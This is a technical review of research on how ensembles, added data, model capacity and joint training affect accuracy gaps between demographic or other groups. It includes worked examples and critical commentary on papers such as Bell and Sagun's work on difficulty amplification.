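*FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023) reported that averaging several networks' predictions helps the worst-served groups most, mainly for groups defined by the class to be predicted. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) tested averages of ten networks on 15 combinations of task and demographic group in face photographs and chest X-rays. Performance always improved, but some gaps between groups widened. When the networks judged whether a face was over 40, accuracy rose by 2.2 points, but the gap in true positive rates between men and women grew by 1.7 points. When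 they judged gender, the gap in true positive rates between age groups narrowed by 0.7 points. Where averaging changed the gaps, the effect was stronger with larger networks.

The two sets of results are compatible because Claucich and colleagues compared total accuracy. In the age task, averaging raised the true positive rate only for men, but it reduced false positives for both groups, and more so for women. Women did benefit, but a score based on true positives doesn't reflect the drop in false positives.

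Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the uneven benefits to disagreement between the networks. Averaging helps most on the group the networks disagree about most, which may be the one they already serve better. To test this, they built two artificial groups from pictures of clothes. Inputs in one group showed two different shirts, and inputs in the other showed the same shirt twice. The networks disagreed more about the first group, and only that group gained from averaging. *OxEnsemble* (2025) also notes that averaging does not guarantee fairness gains, and gives formal conditions under which they occur.

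### When extra data makes a group worse off

Under the power-law curves, more data never hurts. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues found an exception in skin-lesion data combined from several studies. The largest study contained only images of benign lesions and supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. Leaving it out raised the AUC on the remaining studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Striving for data-model efficiency*, use the term "negative data externality" for cases where adding examples from one source raises the expected error for some group. Their first example fits a line with a single intercept to two groups that need different intercepts. As group B supplies more data, the line moves further from the one that fits group A. Giving each group its own intercept solves this. In their second example, the same line is right for both groups, but B's outcomes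 are noisier. Adding a modest amount of data from B makes the fitted line less accurate for A, while adding a very large amount makes it more accurate. Splitting the model by group would lose that improvement, so they recommend giving the noisier examples less weight.

Borrowing data from another group can help when a group has few examples of its own and hurt when it has many. Suppose we want to estimate group A's average outcome from *n* examples, the outcomes have a variance of 1, and group B's average differs from A's by 0.2. Using A's data alone gives an expected squared error of 1/*n*. Adding *n* examples from B halves the variance of the estimate but shifts it 0.1 away from A's average on average, so the error is 1/(2*n*) + 0.01. Borrowing therefore helps if A has fewer than 50 examples and hurts if it has more. Rolf, Packer and colleagues found a similar pattern in their book-review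 results, where reviews from another genre tended to reduce accuracy only once the training set contained enough reviews from the genre in question, although the loss was small.

Results from hospitals are less consistent. *When More is Less* (2023) reports that adding a second hospital's data reduced worst-group accuracy in 43% of cases, even when the test patients came from the added hospital. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) attribute such losses to a trade-off between the benefit of more data and the harm from data that differ from the target population.

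Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one of 12 American hospitals, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy for White and Black patients, but nearly every addition reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Increasing a group's number of examples or its share of the training data did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. The small test sets weaken this evidence, as each had only 400 patients. If 40 of them belong to a group and the model classifies 90% of those 40 correctly, the group's measured accuracy has a standard error of almost five percentage points.

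In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer a way to predict which groups will benefit from a larger share of the training data. They took networks already trained on a mix of groups and retrained the last layer, varying one group's share from 0 to 100% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether it was retrained on no older patients or only older patients. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was retrained without any images from that source. A larger share did not reliably help groups with high initial error or groups that were scarce in the initial training data.

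The best predictor of how much a group's share of the data matters was how differently the network represented two groups internally when their members had the same label. If the representations are similar, the network learns much the same thing from examples of either group. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by X-ray view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. But only the last layer was retrained, which limits how much a group's share can matter. When Alloula and colleagues trained whole networks, the effects on the loss were up to ten times as strong.

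### More flexibility with the same data

Suppose a simple model has 10 parameters for each group and a flexible one has 50, and the flexible model removes 0.01 of misfit in each group. If the noise is 0.2, the 40 extra parameters add about 0.2 × 40/*n*, or 8/*n*, of variance, where *n* is the number of examples from the group. The flexible model therefore lowers error for a group with more than 800 examples and raises it for a smaller group. The table leaves out noise, which is the same for both models.

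| Misfit plus variance | Group A, 10,000 examples | Group B, 500 examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0.0102 | 0.0140 | 0.0038 |
| Flexible model | 0.0010 | 0.0200 | 0.0190 |

The gap grows fivefold, and B does worse than before. But if B's rule is more complicated, so that the simple model's misfit for B is 0.05, the threshold for B drops to 160 examples. The flexible model then cuts B's avoidable error from 0.054 to 0.020 and more than halves the gap. A group with few examples and a complicated rule may gain or lose the most, depending on whether the flexible model removes more misfit than it adds variance.

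This calculation holds only when there are far fewer parameters than examples, so it doesn't cover overparameterized networks. Within that range, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues found some support for it. Adding group membership to the features could make errors rise more steeply for groups with very few examples, probably because the model had too little data to learn the parts specific to those groups.

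Rolf, Packer and colleagues also compared how well small language models of different sizes recognized toxic comments that mentioned women, men, Christians or Muslims. Larger models sometimes reduced the harm from adding other groups' comments. Deeper models tended to perform better overall, but adding layers could increase that harm for comments about women and Muslims.

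## How difficulty depends on the model, and how joint training can widen the gap

If researchers could tell from the data which group a classifier will perform worse on, they could collect more examples or choose another model before training. One way to try to predict this is to compute data complexity measures separately for each group. These measures score how hard it is to separate the classes in a dataset.

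### Reading difficulty from the data

The overlap score compares the distance between the class averages with the spread within each class. It approaches 0 when the averages are far apart and equals 1 when they coincide. The linear error is the share of examples that the best straight-line rule misclassifies. The boundary share is the share of examples that connect directly to an example of the other class when all the examples are linked by the shortest possible set of connections.

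These measures can disagree, as the earlier example shows. Its single feature *x* is spread evenly between −1 and 1. People in group A are positive when *x* is above 0, and people in group B are positive when *x* is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The table adds group C, which follows A's rule but has a random quarter of its labels flipped.

| Measure | A: one cutoff | B: two cutoffs | C: one cutoff, 25% flipped |
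|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap score | 0.08 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Linear error | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Boundary share, 50 examples | 4% | 8% | about 56% |

A linear model has the same error in B and C. A small decision tree classifies everyone in B correctly, but no model can get below 25% error in C. The overlap score misleadingly rates B as the hardest possible task, because B's positives and negatives both average zero. Only the boundary share distinguishes B, which a linear model fits poorly, from C, which is noisy. But the boundary share also depends on sample size. With 500 examples it would fall to 0.4% for A and 0.8% for B, so a group can look more complex just because it has few examples.

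Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *Uncovering Fairness through Data Complexity as an Early Indicator*, tested whether differences in complexity between groups predict unfair results. They used 73 synthetic datasets, all but one distorted in a known way, and computed 14 complexity measures for a privileged and an unprivileged group in each. They trained three classifiers on every dataset: logistic regression, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the ten most similar cases. They counted a result as unfair if the groups differed by more than 0.1 in the share of people predicted positive, in the true positive rate, or in the share of positive predictions that were wrong.

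When the simulation recorded people's resources inaccurately or left them out of the data, the complexity measures barely differed between groups, and the classifiers' results also stayed within the limits. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues conclude that equal complexity does not rule out biased data. Historical disadvantage and mismeasured outcomes produced moderate to large differences in complexity.

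Under-representing one group produced the largest differences. The results were the most unfair of any scenario when the sampling depended on people's resources, but almost all stayed within the limits when it simply reduced the group's size. Reducing the group's size doesn't change its rule, so much of the apparent complexity may come from the smaller sample.

The researchers next searched for rules of the form "if the groups differ by more than 0.1 on this measure, the result is unfair", and checked them on 30 real tasks. Each cell in the table shows first how often results were unfair when the groups differed on the measure, and then how often they were unfair across all the datasets.

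| Measure on which groups differ | Unfair result | Synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | Positive predictions, logistic regression | 97% (all: 59%) | 89% (all: 67%) |
| Class imbalance | True positive rate, logistic regression | 55% (all: 38%) | 67% (all: 50%) |
| Boundary share | True positive rate, nearest neighbours | 91% (all: 26%) | 56% (all: 40%) |
| Boundary share | True positive rate, logistic regression | 91% (all: 38%) | 67% (all: 50%) |
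| Non-linearity | True positive rate, logistic regression | 80% (all: 38%) | 67% (all: 50%) |

Class imbalance, which is how far a group's positives and negatives are from half and half, is the most reliable warning sign, but it has little to do with difficulty. If 50% of one group and 20% of another are truly positive, a classifier that makes no mistakes will predict "positive" at those same rates, and so count as unfair by the first criterion.

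The true positive rate does measure errors, but the rules for it held less well on real data. When groups differed in boundary share, the nearest-neighbour classifier had unequal true positive rates in 10 of 11 synthetic datasets but only 5 of 9 real tasks. It also had unequal rates in 7 of the other 21 real tasks. The real tasks come from 24 varied datasets, including one in which the "groups" are red and white wines. Because Suárez Ferreira and colleagues used absolute differences in complexity, the rules don't show that the group with more complex data has more errors.

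Non-linearity, in the last row, is the error of a linear classifier on artificial points placed between real examples. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues suggest that trees or other flexible models may be fairer than logistic regression when straight lines separate the classes well in only one group. The example of groups A and B supports this, but their own evidence is limited. Only ten synthetic datasets differed in non-linearity, and their search would have returned a matching rule for decision trees only if at least eight of the ten had been unfair. The absence of such a rule is therefore weak evidence that trees were fairer.

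### Difficulty rankings that change with the model

Bell and Sagun (2023) argue in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* that difficulty depends on both the data and the model. They first measured how accurately different models could tell apart each pair of the 20 broad classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, was nearly perfect at telling flowers from aquatic mammals but much less accurate at telling insects from other invertebrates.

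They repeated this with nine other models. The simplest was a support vector machine, a classical method that can draw curved boundaries, and the largest used features from a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images. Pairs that were hard for one model tended to be hard for each of the others, so part of the difficulty seems to lie in the data. But this overlap was weak between some models, including between the support vector machine and the large pretrained network.

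Bell and Sagun then compared the models' rankings with the distance between the average images of the two classes, which can be measured without training a model. The rankings accounted for only about 6% of the variation in distance (R² = 0.058). Greater distance went with higher accuracy for some pairs of classes and lower accuracy for others.

This does not necessarily contradict the association rules, because the two papers tested different things. Bell and Sagun tried to match a full ranking of class pairs in photographs. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues predicted whether a difference would cross a threshold, mostly in tables with a few dozen columns or fewer, and their strongest rule was about base rates, which Bell and Sagun's comparison leaves out.

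The measures differ too. The distance between class averages is a crude measure because two classes can have the same average and still be perfectly separable, which is also why the overlap score failed on group B. Averaging photographs in which animals appear in different places and poses discards most of what a network uses to recognize them. The low R² is therefore good evidence against this measure but only weak evidence against others.

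Some of the other measures do depend on a model, though. The linear error is the error of a linear classifier, and another of the 14 measures is the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier. Both come from training a simple model, so they are likely to predict the errors of similar models best. Bell and Sagun's rankings are consistent with this, since the pairs that were hard for a small fully connected network were broadly the same as those that were hard for LeNet, a small early image network. To find out which group will be harder for a large network, a researcher probably has to train a similar network.

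### Training an easy and a hard group together

Much of Bell and Sagun's paper concerns what happens when one network has to learn an easy group and a hard one at once. They first train a separate network on each group, using equal numbers of examples, and call the resulting difference in accuracy the estimated disparity. They then train a single network on both groups and call the difference the observed disparity. The amplification factor is

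*k* = observed disparity / estimated disparity

Suppose separate networks misclassify 10% of group A and 20% of group B, while a joint network misclassifies 9% and 24%. The estimated disparity is 10 points, the observed disparity is 15, and *k* is 1.5. Bell and Sagun call it difficulty amplification when the observed disparity exceeds the estimated one.

They attribute it to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error on the training examples. A simple pattern that fits many examples reduces that error quickly, so the network learns it early. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes how a language model's loss (the measure of error that training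 reduces) drops once the model has found one feature that predicts an example well, even if it has not learned the deeper features.

Simplicity bias is best known for making models rely on spurious correlations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trained image classifiers on data containing a misleading clue. When the clue was simple, such as the opacity of a watermark, the classifiers relied on it almost exclusively, and accuracy fell steeply for the groups in which it did not predict the correct label.

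Bell and Sagun claim that even without a misleading clue, a network may favour the group whose pattern is simpler. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyses a different effect, in which ordinary training favours a majority group and neglects features that matter only to the minority. Its theory assumes groups of unequal size, whereas Bell and Sagun's groups are balanced.

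To test the idea, they combined two pairs of CIFAR-100 classes into one yes-or-no task. The easy group was flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group was medium-sized mammals and carnivores. The network had to give one answer for aquatic mammals and medium-sized mammals, and the other for flowers and carnivores. Both groups had the same proportion of each answer.

ResNet-18's accuracy on the training images rose faster for the easy group but eventually reached 100% for both groups. On new images, accuracy remained lower for the hard group. The gap was widest after a few training steps, then narrowed slightly and levelled off above the estimated disparity. It stayed above that estimate mainly because the hard group did worse than under separate training.

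The timing fits simplicity bias. Early training steps mostly improve predictions for the easy group. Once the network gets those right, the remaining errors come from the hard group, which then catches up on the training images. The network may partly be memorizing those images, which would explain why the improvement does not carry over to new ones, but the experiment did not test this. Bell and Sagun found similar results with pictures of clothes and handwritten letters, but with letters the observed gap dropped below the estimated one for part of the training, and the final amplification was slight.

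### Architecture, width and training time

To estimate *k* more reliably, Bell and Sagun built 30 tasks of this kind. They then regressed the observed disparity on the estimated disparity, controlling for how easily the network could separate the other pairings of the four classes.

| Model or setting | Amplification factor *k* |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.19 ± 0.12 |
| LeNet | 0.84 ± 0.04 |
| ResNet-18, made wider | Falls rapidly to almost 1 |
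| ResNet-18, trained for longer | Peaks at about 1.2 early on, then levels off just above 1 |
| ResNet-18, stronger weight decay | Almost no change |
| ResNet-18, gradient penalty | Below 1 at every setting tested |

If the ranges are standard errors, as in the paper's chart of *k* against accuracy, the value for ResNet-18 is only about 1.6 standard errors above 1, which is weak evidence at best that the true value exceeds 1. The evidence that ResNet-18 and LeNet differ is stronger, since their values are about 2.8 standard errors apart.

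Across the ten models, *k* tended to rise with overall accuracy. LeNet's low *k* is not a reason to prefer it, because the simpler models performed poorly on both groups. Bell and Sagun suggest that these models may be too simple to learn the task at all, which would leave both groups with similarly high error.

Greater capacity therefore goes with a higher *k* across architectures, but with a lower *k* across widths of ResNet-18. The two results are compatible if the easy group benefits first. Replacing LeNet with ResNet-18 may take a model from learning little about either group to learning the easy group well. ResNet-18 already classifies the easy group well, so most of the possible improvement from widening it is in the hard group. This explanation is plausible, but the architectures also differ in depth, design and pretraining, so varying the width of ResNet-18 is a cleaner test of capacity.

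Early stopping is the common practice of ending training before the network has fully fitted its training data. A network stopped near the peak in *k* would have a wider gap than if it had trained longer.

Weight decay is a penalty on large parameters, much like the ridge penalty described earlier. Bell and Sagun expected it to raise *k* by pushing the network towards simpler functions, and were surprised that it made almost no difference.

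The gradient penalty instead controls how sharply the network's output changes when the image changes slightly. It adds to the loss whenever that sharpness departs from a target. Lower targets favour simpler functions, so if *k* reflects a preference for simplicity, I would expect it to depend on the target. But *k* fell below 1 at every target. Bell and Sagun see the penalty as a promising way to counteract simplicity bias. I think the result fits their explanation less well than they suggest, because even low targets reduced amplification. A lower *k* could also come from worse learning overall, as it probably does for LeNet.

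### Faces and household objects

The CIFAR-100 groups are artificial, so Bell and Sagun also studied two datasets of real photographs. One of them, FairFace, contains about 98,000 faces, with annotators' judgements of each person's age and race. The researchers trained ResNet-18 to place each face in one of nine age brackets. They gave every racial group the same number of images and the same distribution of ages, so neither under-representation nor a link between race and age could explain the gaps.

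The jointly trained network was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled black. Compared with separate training, joint training widened the accuracy gaps between this group and the others in all but one comparison. It narrowed every gap between faces labelled white and the other groups. If both sets of comparisons ignore which group is ahead, the one exception must be the gap between black-labelled and white-labelled faces, which joint training narrowed. Joint training therefore widened some racial gaps and narrowed others.

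Dollar Street contains nearly 24,000 photographs of people and everyday objects from households around the world, in 138 categories. Bell and Sagun divided the photographs into four equal groups by household income. They trained a single layer on top of a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Joint training widened the gap between the poorest quarter and each of the other quarters, but slightly narrowed the gaps between the richest quarter and the two middle quarters.

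This evidence is weaker than the FairFace result because Bell and Sagun could not match the mix of objects across income groups. Another complication is that the models were pretrained on ImageNet, which under-represents many parts of the world. Bell and Sagun accept that this could make images from poorer households harder to classify, but argue that it can't explain amplification. Their argument is somewhat persuasive because the separate and joint models used the same pretrained features.

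### Is joint training responsible?

*k* can exceed 1 even when joint training helps both groups, as in the last row of this invented example. A *k* above 1 therefore doesn't show that the network got better on the easy group by getting worse on the hard one.

| | Errors when trained separately (easy, hard) | Errors when trained together (easy, hard) | Gap, separate | Gap, together | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
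| Weak network | 30%, 40% | 34%, 42% | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Strong network | 2%, 8% | 2%, 9.5% | 6 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| Groups that learn from each other | 10%, 20% | 4%, 17% | 10 | 13 | 1.3 |

The weak network has the best *k* but misclassifies 42% of the hard group. The strong network amplifies the gap but makes less than a quarter as many errors on that group. Choosing between the two by *k* would select the network that is worse for every group.

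Noise also makes *k* understate how much joint training widens the avoidable gap. Suppose noise contributes 10 points to the gap under both separate and joint training, while the avoidable part grows from 2 points under separate training to 6 under joint training. The avoidable gap has tripled, but *k* is only 16/12, or about 1.3. Subtracting the estimated disparity from the observed one gives 4 points, however much noise contributes. The noise cancels exactly only under squared loss, but the difference is still easier to interpret than the ratio.

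The ratio is also unstable when the estimated disparity is small. We can roughly calculate *k* for some results from earlier sections, though the groups there were not always balanced. For the XGBoost credit scores, *k* is 0.98. For Tan and colleagues' medical images, *k* is 0.89 for skin cancer by age but 4 for chest X-rays by race, where the two gaps are only 0.1 and 0.4 AUC points. Bell and Sagun's regression over 30 tasks avoids dividing by small numbers, but its slope describes how the two disparities rise together across tasks. With several control variables in the regression, a slope above 1 doesn't guarantee that the observed gap is the wider one in any particular task.

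A more serious problem is that separate and joint training use different amounts of data. In the CIFAR-100 task, the joint network saw twice as many images as each separate one. Bell and Sagun reply that average accuracy was higher under separate training, which suggests that the larger training set did not cause the wider gap. Their reply is convincing for that task, because the joint network saw the same images of the hard group as the separate network, plus others, and still did worse on that group.

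The reply doesn't apply to the real photographs. FairFace has seven racial groups and Dollar Street has four income groups, so the joint networks were trained on seven and four times as many images as the separate ones. A network trained on few images may do poorly on every group, which keeps the gap small. More images may then help the easier groups first, and the gap would widen even if sharing a network hurt no group.

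Whether this matters depends on how much a network can learn about one group from another group's examples. Alloula and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. When they divided the digits by colour, accuracy on red and green digits hardly depended on how many of each the final stage of training included, because what the network learns from a red 7 also applies to a green 7. Accuracy did depend on the mix when they divided the digits into low and high. It fell sharply for either group as that group's share fell, because the network learns little about 7s from 2s.

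If the racial groups in FairFace resemble the colours, each separate network effectively has one-seventh of the joint network's useful data, and *k* mostly reflects the size of the training set. If they resemble the low and high digits, this difference in data matters much less. Training another joint network on a seventh of each group's images, so that its total matches that of a separate network, could test this. The smaller joint network would have fewer images of each group than the separate network for that group, while the original joint network has more images in total. If the gap widened relative to the separate networks in both cases, the amount of data would be an unlikely explanation.

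Conflicting rules could also widen a gap without any preference for simplicity, if the model can't tell the groups apart and has to blend the rules. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), classifiers trained to identify the group had AUCs ranging from 0.642 to 0.986 across 11 combinations of medical dataset and attribute. Blending is an unlikely cause of the gap in the CIFAR-100 task, because the groups there consist of different classes of object. But the joint network in that task also has to tell carnivores from aquatic mammals, which a network trained only on the hard group never has to do. The regression controls for such confusions only approximately.

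A later paper, *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024), confirms mathematically that amplification can occur even when groups are balanced. But joint training doesn't always widen the gap. In an experiment from the same paper, green digits had more wrong labels than red ones, and joint training narrowed the gap because the network could learn from the more accurately labeled red examples.

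### Extra data for the harder group

Bell and Sagun tried two remedies on FairFace, after discarding some images to balance the groups. First, they put back the unused black-labelled faces, making that group about 1.6 times as large as each of the others. This substantially reduced its accuracy gap with every other group. Second, they kept the balanced data but sampled black-labelled faces twice as often during training. This also narrowed the gaps, but by less.

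That order makes sense if variance is part of the problem, because repeating an image adds no new face. Oversampling may still help by giving the hard group's errors more weight throughout training. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* proposes a similar approach for language models, without group labels. The method sorts training examples into easy and difficult by how their loss changes during training, then repeats or rephrases the difficult ones so that the model learns both kinds at a more even pace.

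Oversampling one group leaves fewer draws for the others and may raise their errors, so a narrower gap is not always an improvement. Alloula and colleagues found that poorly served groups do not reliably gain from a larger share, which is another reason not to treat Bell and Sagun's FairFace result as a general rule. The two results don't directly conflict. Bell and Sagun trained a whole network from scratch, and Alloula and colleagues also found stronger effects in that setting. Bell and Sagun's first remedy also added images instead of replacing those of other groups.

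Balancing the difficulty of individual cases has been less successful. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, trained networks to outline breast tumours in MRI scans. Because this is segmentation rather than classification, they scored each outline by how closely it overlapped with an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match. With 349 patients in each of three age groups, the average score was 0.730 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 for the oldest group.

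The researchers then gave every age group the same mix of 143 easy and 206 hard cases. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups hardly changed, falling from 0.040 to 0.036. They conclude that younger patients' cases are intrinsically harder to learn.

But their definition of a hard case depends on a model. They sorted cases by how well an existing automatic system had outlined the tumour, as judged by two experts and by comparison with expert outlines. Two cases that this system outlined badly may not be equally hard for another network, and the hard cases among younger patients may be harder than those among older ones. The experiment rules out a simple imbalance of easy and hard cases, as measured with this system, but doesn't establish that the remaining gap is intrinsic.

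The gap may also come from differences in the tumours, which were 66% larger on average in the younger group and varied more in size. A group with more varied cases may need more examples to reach the same accuracy, but Parikh and colleagues kept the number of patients equal in every experiment. Training with additional younger patients would test whether this variety causes the gap, and training a different kind of network would test how much of the gap depends on the model.

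## What mathematical models predict when a model grows

Experiments with real networks usually change several things at once, so some theorists study models simple enough to solve mathematically. They specify how each group's data are generated, let the numbers of examples, input features and parameters grow in proportion, and derive each group's expected error. Two such analyses seem to disagree. In one, making the model larger helps the minority group, while in the other it can widen the gap between groups.

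### Two groups with different rules

*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) analyzes regression with a majority and a minority group whose features have the same distribution. In each group, the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, but the weights differ between groups. The angle between the two sets of weights measures how much they conflict. If the two sets are equally large, they are identical at 0° and opposite at 180°. The model isn't given group membership and can't infer it from the features.

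The learner is a random-feature model. This resembles a neural network with one hidden layer, except that the hidden layer's weights are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. If the model has *N* random features and *n* training examples, its ratio of parameters to examples is

*γ* = *N*/*n*

The model is overparameterized when *γ* > 1, so many settings of the output weights fit the training data exactly. Training leads to the one with the smallest norm.

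Maity and colleagues measure the minority's error as the squared distance between the prediction and the minority's true rule, which leaves out noise. They split this error into variance, which comes from random errors in the training outcomes, and bias, which is everything else. Their variance is narrower than the one defined earlier because they count the effect of which people were sampled as bias. Part of the bias arises because the majority's examples pull the model towards a rule that is wrong for the minority.

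Beyond *γ* = 1, both parts of the error fall or stay level as the model grows, for every angle and majority share that Maity and colleagues plot. They write in their abstract that overparameterization "always improves" minority performance, but in the text they claim only that it improves or does not harm it. Their theorem gives formulas for the limiting error, and they find the trend by plotting those formulas, so they have not proved that it always holds.

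A lot of error also remains. The next table gives the limiting error when there are far more examples than inputs and far more random features than examples, and the majority makes up 80% of the data. For comparison, a model that predicts zero for everyone has an error of 1 in both groups.

| Angle between rules | Majority error | Minority error | Error in both groups with balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
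| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 180° | 0.16 | 2.56 | 1.00 |

Whenever the rules differ, the minority's error is 16 times the majority's, regardless of the number of random features. A model too small to learn anything predicts roughly zero. Replacing it with the large model when the angle is 60° reduces the minority's error from 1 to 0.64 but opens a gap of 0.60 between the groups. At 90° or more, the minority's error is higher with the large model than with the small one. These results don't contradict Maity and colleagues' claim, which covers only growth beyond *γ* = 1 and so has little bearing on replacing a small model with a large one.

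The last column shows the effect of subsampling, or discarding majority examples at random until the groups are the same size. With 1,000 examples and an 80% majority, this leaves only 400. Maity and colleagues find that subsampling helps the minority most when the rules conflict strongly and the imbalance is large. When the rules are nearly the same, it can do slightly worse than ordinary training in large models, because it discards useful data.

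The paper doesn't consider how subsampling harms the majority. At 60° the majority's error rises from 0.04 to 0.25, which might be acceptable. At 180° the two rules cancel, and the minority's error falls by more than half only because the balanced model predicts zero for everyone, which is a clear case of levelling down.

The finding also holds only partly for classification. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, Maity and colleagues found that overparameterization always reduced the majority's error, but it reduced the minority's error only when the angle was acute and increased it when the angle was obtuse. The reason may be geometric. When features spread evenly in all directions, a classifier that follows the majority's rule exactly misclassifies a share *θ*/180° of the minority, where *θ* is the angle. That share is 33% at 60° and 67% at 120°. If a model's minority error starts near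 50%, gradually learning the majority's rule therefore lowers that error at 60° and raises it at 120°.

### More inputs or more random features

Maity and colleagues began with plain linear regression and got the opposite result. When noise was weak and the groups followed similar rules, the minority's error grew as the model became more overparameterized. They found this unsatisfactory because it didn't match experiments with neural networks, and they moved the analysis to an appendix.

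The two results differ because a linear model has one parameter per input. It can only grow by receiving more inputs, and *γ* is then the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. If both groups have the same rule, the error above *γ* = 1 is

*s* × (1 − 1/*γ*) + *t*/(*γ* − 1)

where *s* is the strength of the signal and *t* is the noise variance. The second term is variance, and it shrinks as the model grows. The first arises because *n* examples can reveal only *n* directions of a rule that has more than *n* inputs. With *s* = 1 and *t* = 0.1, the error rises from 0.60 at *γ* = 2 to 0.91 at *γ* = 10.

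If the rules are opposite and the majority is 80%, the minority's error falls instead, from 2.52 towards 1.24, which is closer to 1, the error from always predicting zero. The error falls because the model is learning less of the majority's rule, and the calculation gives no evidence that it is learning the minority's. These figures use a recalculated term for the conflict between the rules, because the appendix's version gives twice the correct value when everyone belongs to the majority.

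Adding inputs while holding the number of examples and the total signal fixed makes the task harder, whereas adding random features doesn't change the task. Widening a network in practice is closer to adding random features, so the random-feature result is more relevant.

However, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that an overparameterized random-feature model behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, whose strength depends on the degree of overparameterization. They study data with a core feature, such as a boat, and a spurious one, such as the blue water behind it. To measure reliance on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object and check whether the model's output still correlates with the original label.

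With enough examples and no penalty on large weights, linear regression does not rely on the spurious feature on average, but adding a penalty makes it do so. Suppose the label equals the core feature, both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. With unlimited data and a penalty of 0.5, the model gives the core feature a weight of 0.53 and the spurious one 0.25, because spreading the weight over two similar features keeps both weights small. If both features take the values 1 and −1, the squared error is 0.05 for people whose features agree and 0.51 for those whose features disagree. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. Someone who tunes a model for average accuracy will therefore accept some of this reliance, which leads to larger errors for whichever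 group lacks the usual association.

### When joint training widens the gap

Subramonian and colleagues allow the groups to differ in more ways. The groups' features can have different variances and correlations, one group's outcomes can be noisier than another's, and their rules can be the same or different. The model multiplies the *d* inputs by a random matrix to get *m* new numbers, then fits a ridge regression to them. This is a neural network with one random, linear hidden layer of size *m*.

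They measure amplification with Bell and Sagun's factor *k*, which is the gap under joint training (the observed disparity) divided by the gap under separate training (the expected disparity). Like Maity and colleagues, they leave noise out of the error, so these gaps are differences in avoidable error only.

Amplification can arise even with balanced data and no spurious correlation. Suppose both groups have unlimited examples, the squared distance between their rules is 1, and the features have variance 2 in group A and 1 in group B. Separate models learn both rules perfectly, so the expected disparity is zero. A joint model can't match both rules, and its weights end up twice as close to A's rule because the same mistake in the weights causes more error where features vary more. The error is 0.22 for A and 0.44 for B. The whole gap comes from joint training, and *k* is infinite. Increasing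 *m* beyond *d* doesn't help, because a model with *m* = *d* can already express every linear rule.

Joint training can also narrow a gap. Suppose groups A and B share one rule with 100 inputs and supply 1,000 examples each, but the noise variance is 0.05 in A and 0.25 in B. Separate regressions have avoidable errors of about 0.006 for A and 0.028 for B. A joint regression has an avoidable error of about 0.008 for both, which is much lower for B and slightly higher for A. The same reasoning applies to Subramonian and colleagues' coloured digits, where 5% of red labels and 25% of green ones were wrong.

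With limited data, the effect of model size depends on the number of inputs relative to the number of examples. The pattern below applies to balanced groups with different rules and almost no penalty.

| Inputs compared with examples | Gap under joint training as *m* grows | Amplification factor *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer inputs | Falls, then levels off above zero | Levels off at a value that depends on the setting |
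| About equal | Rises and levels off at a high value | Levels off far above 1 |
| More inputs | Rises to a peak at *m* = *n*, then falls | Peaks at *m* = *n*, then levels off above 1 |

In every row, *k* starts near 1. A tiny model learns almost nothing whether it trains on one group or two, so the two disparities are nearly the same.

The peak at *m* = *n* is an example of double descent, in which test error rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then falls again. At that size, only one setting of the parameters fits, and it usually needs very large weights to fit the noise. In larger models, many settings fit, and training finds one with small weights. The result in the second row has a similar cause, since a linear model with as many inputs as examples can also only just fit those examples.

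I think the peaks and dips in *k* deserve less weight than the rest of the diagram. With 10,000 examples split evenly, the separate models perform worst at 5,000 parameters, where *k* drops below 1, and the joint model performs worst at 10,000, where *k* rises sharply. Much of this comes from giving the joint model twice as much data, a problem that also affected Bell and Sagun's photographs. The high plateaus are harder to dismiss this way because they persist well past both of these sizes.

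### Penalties, stopping times and gaps that remain

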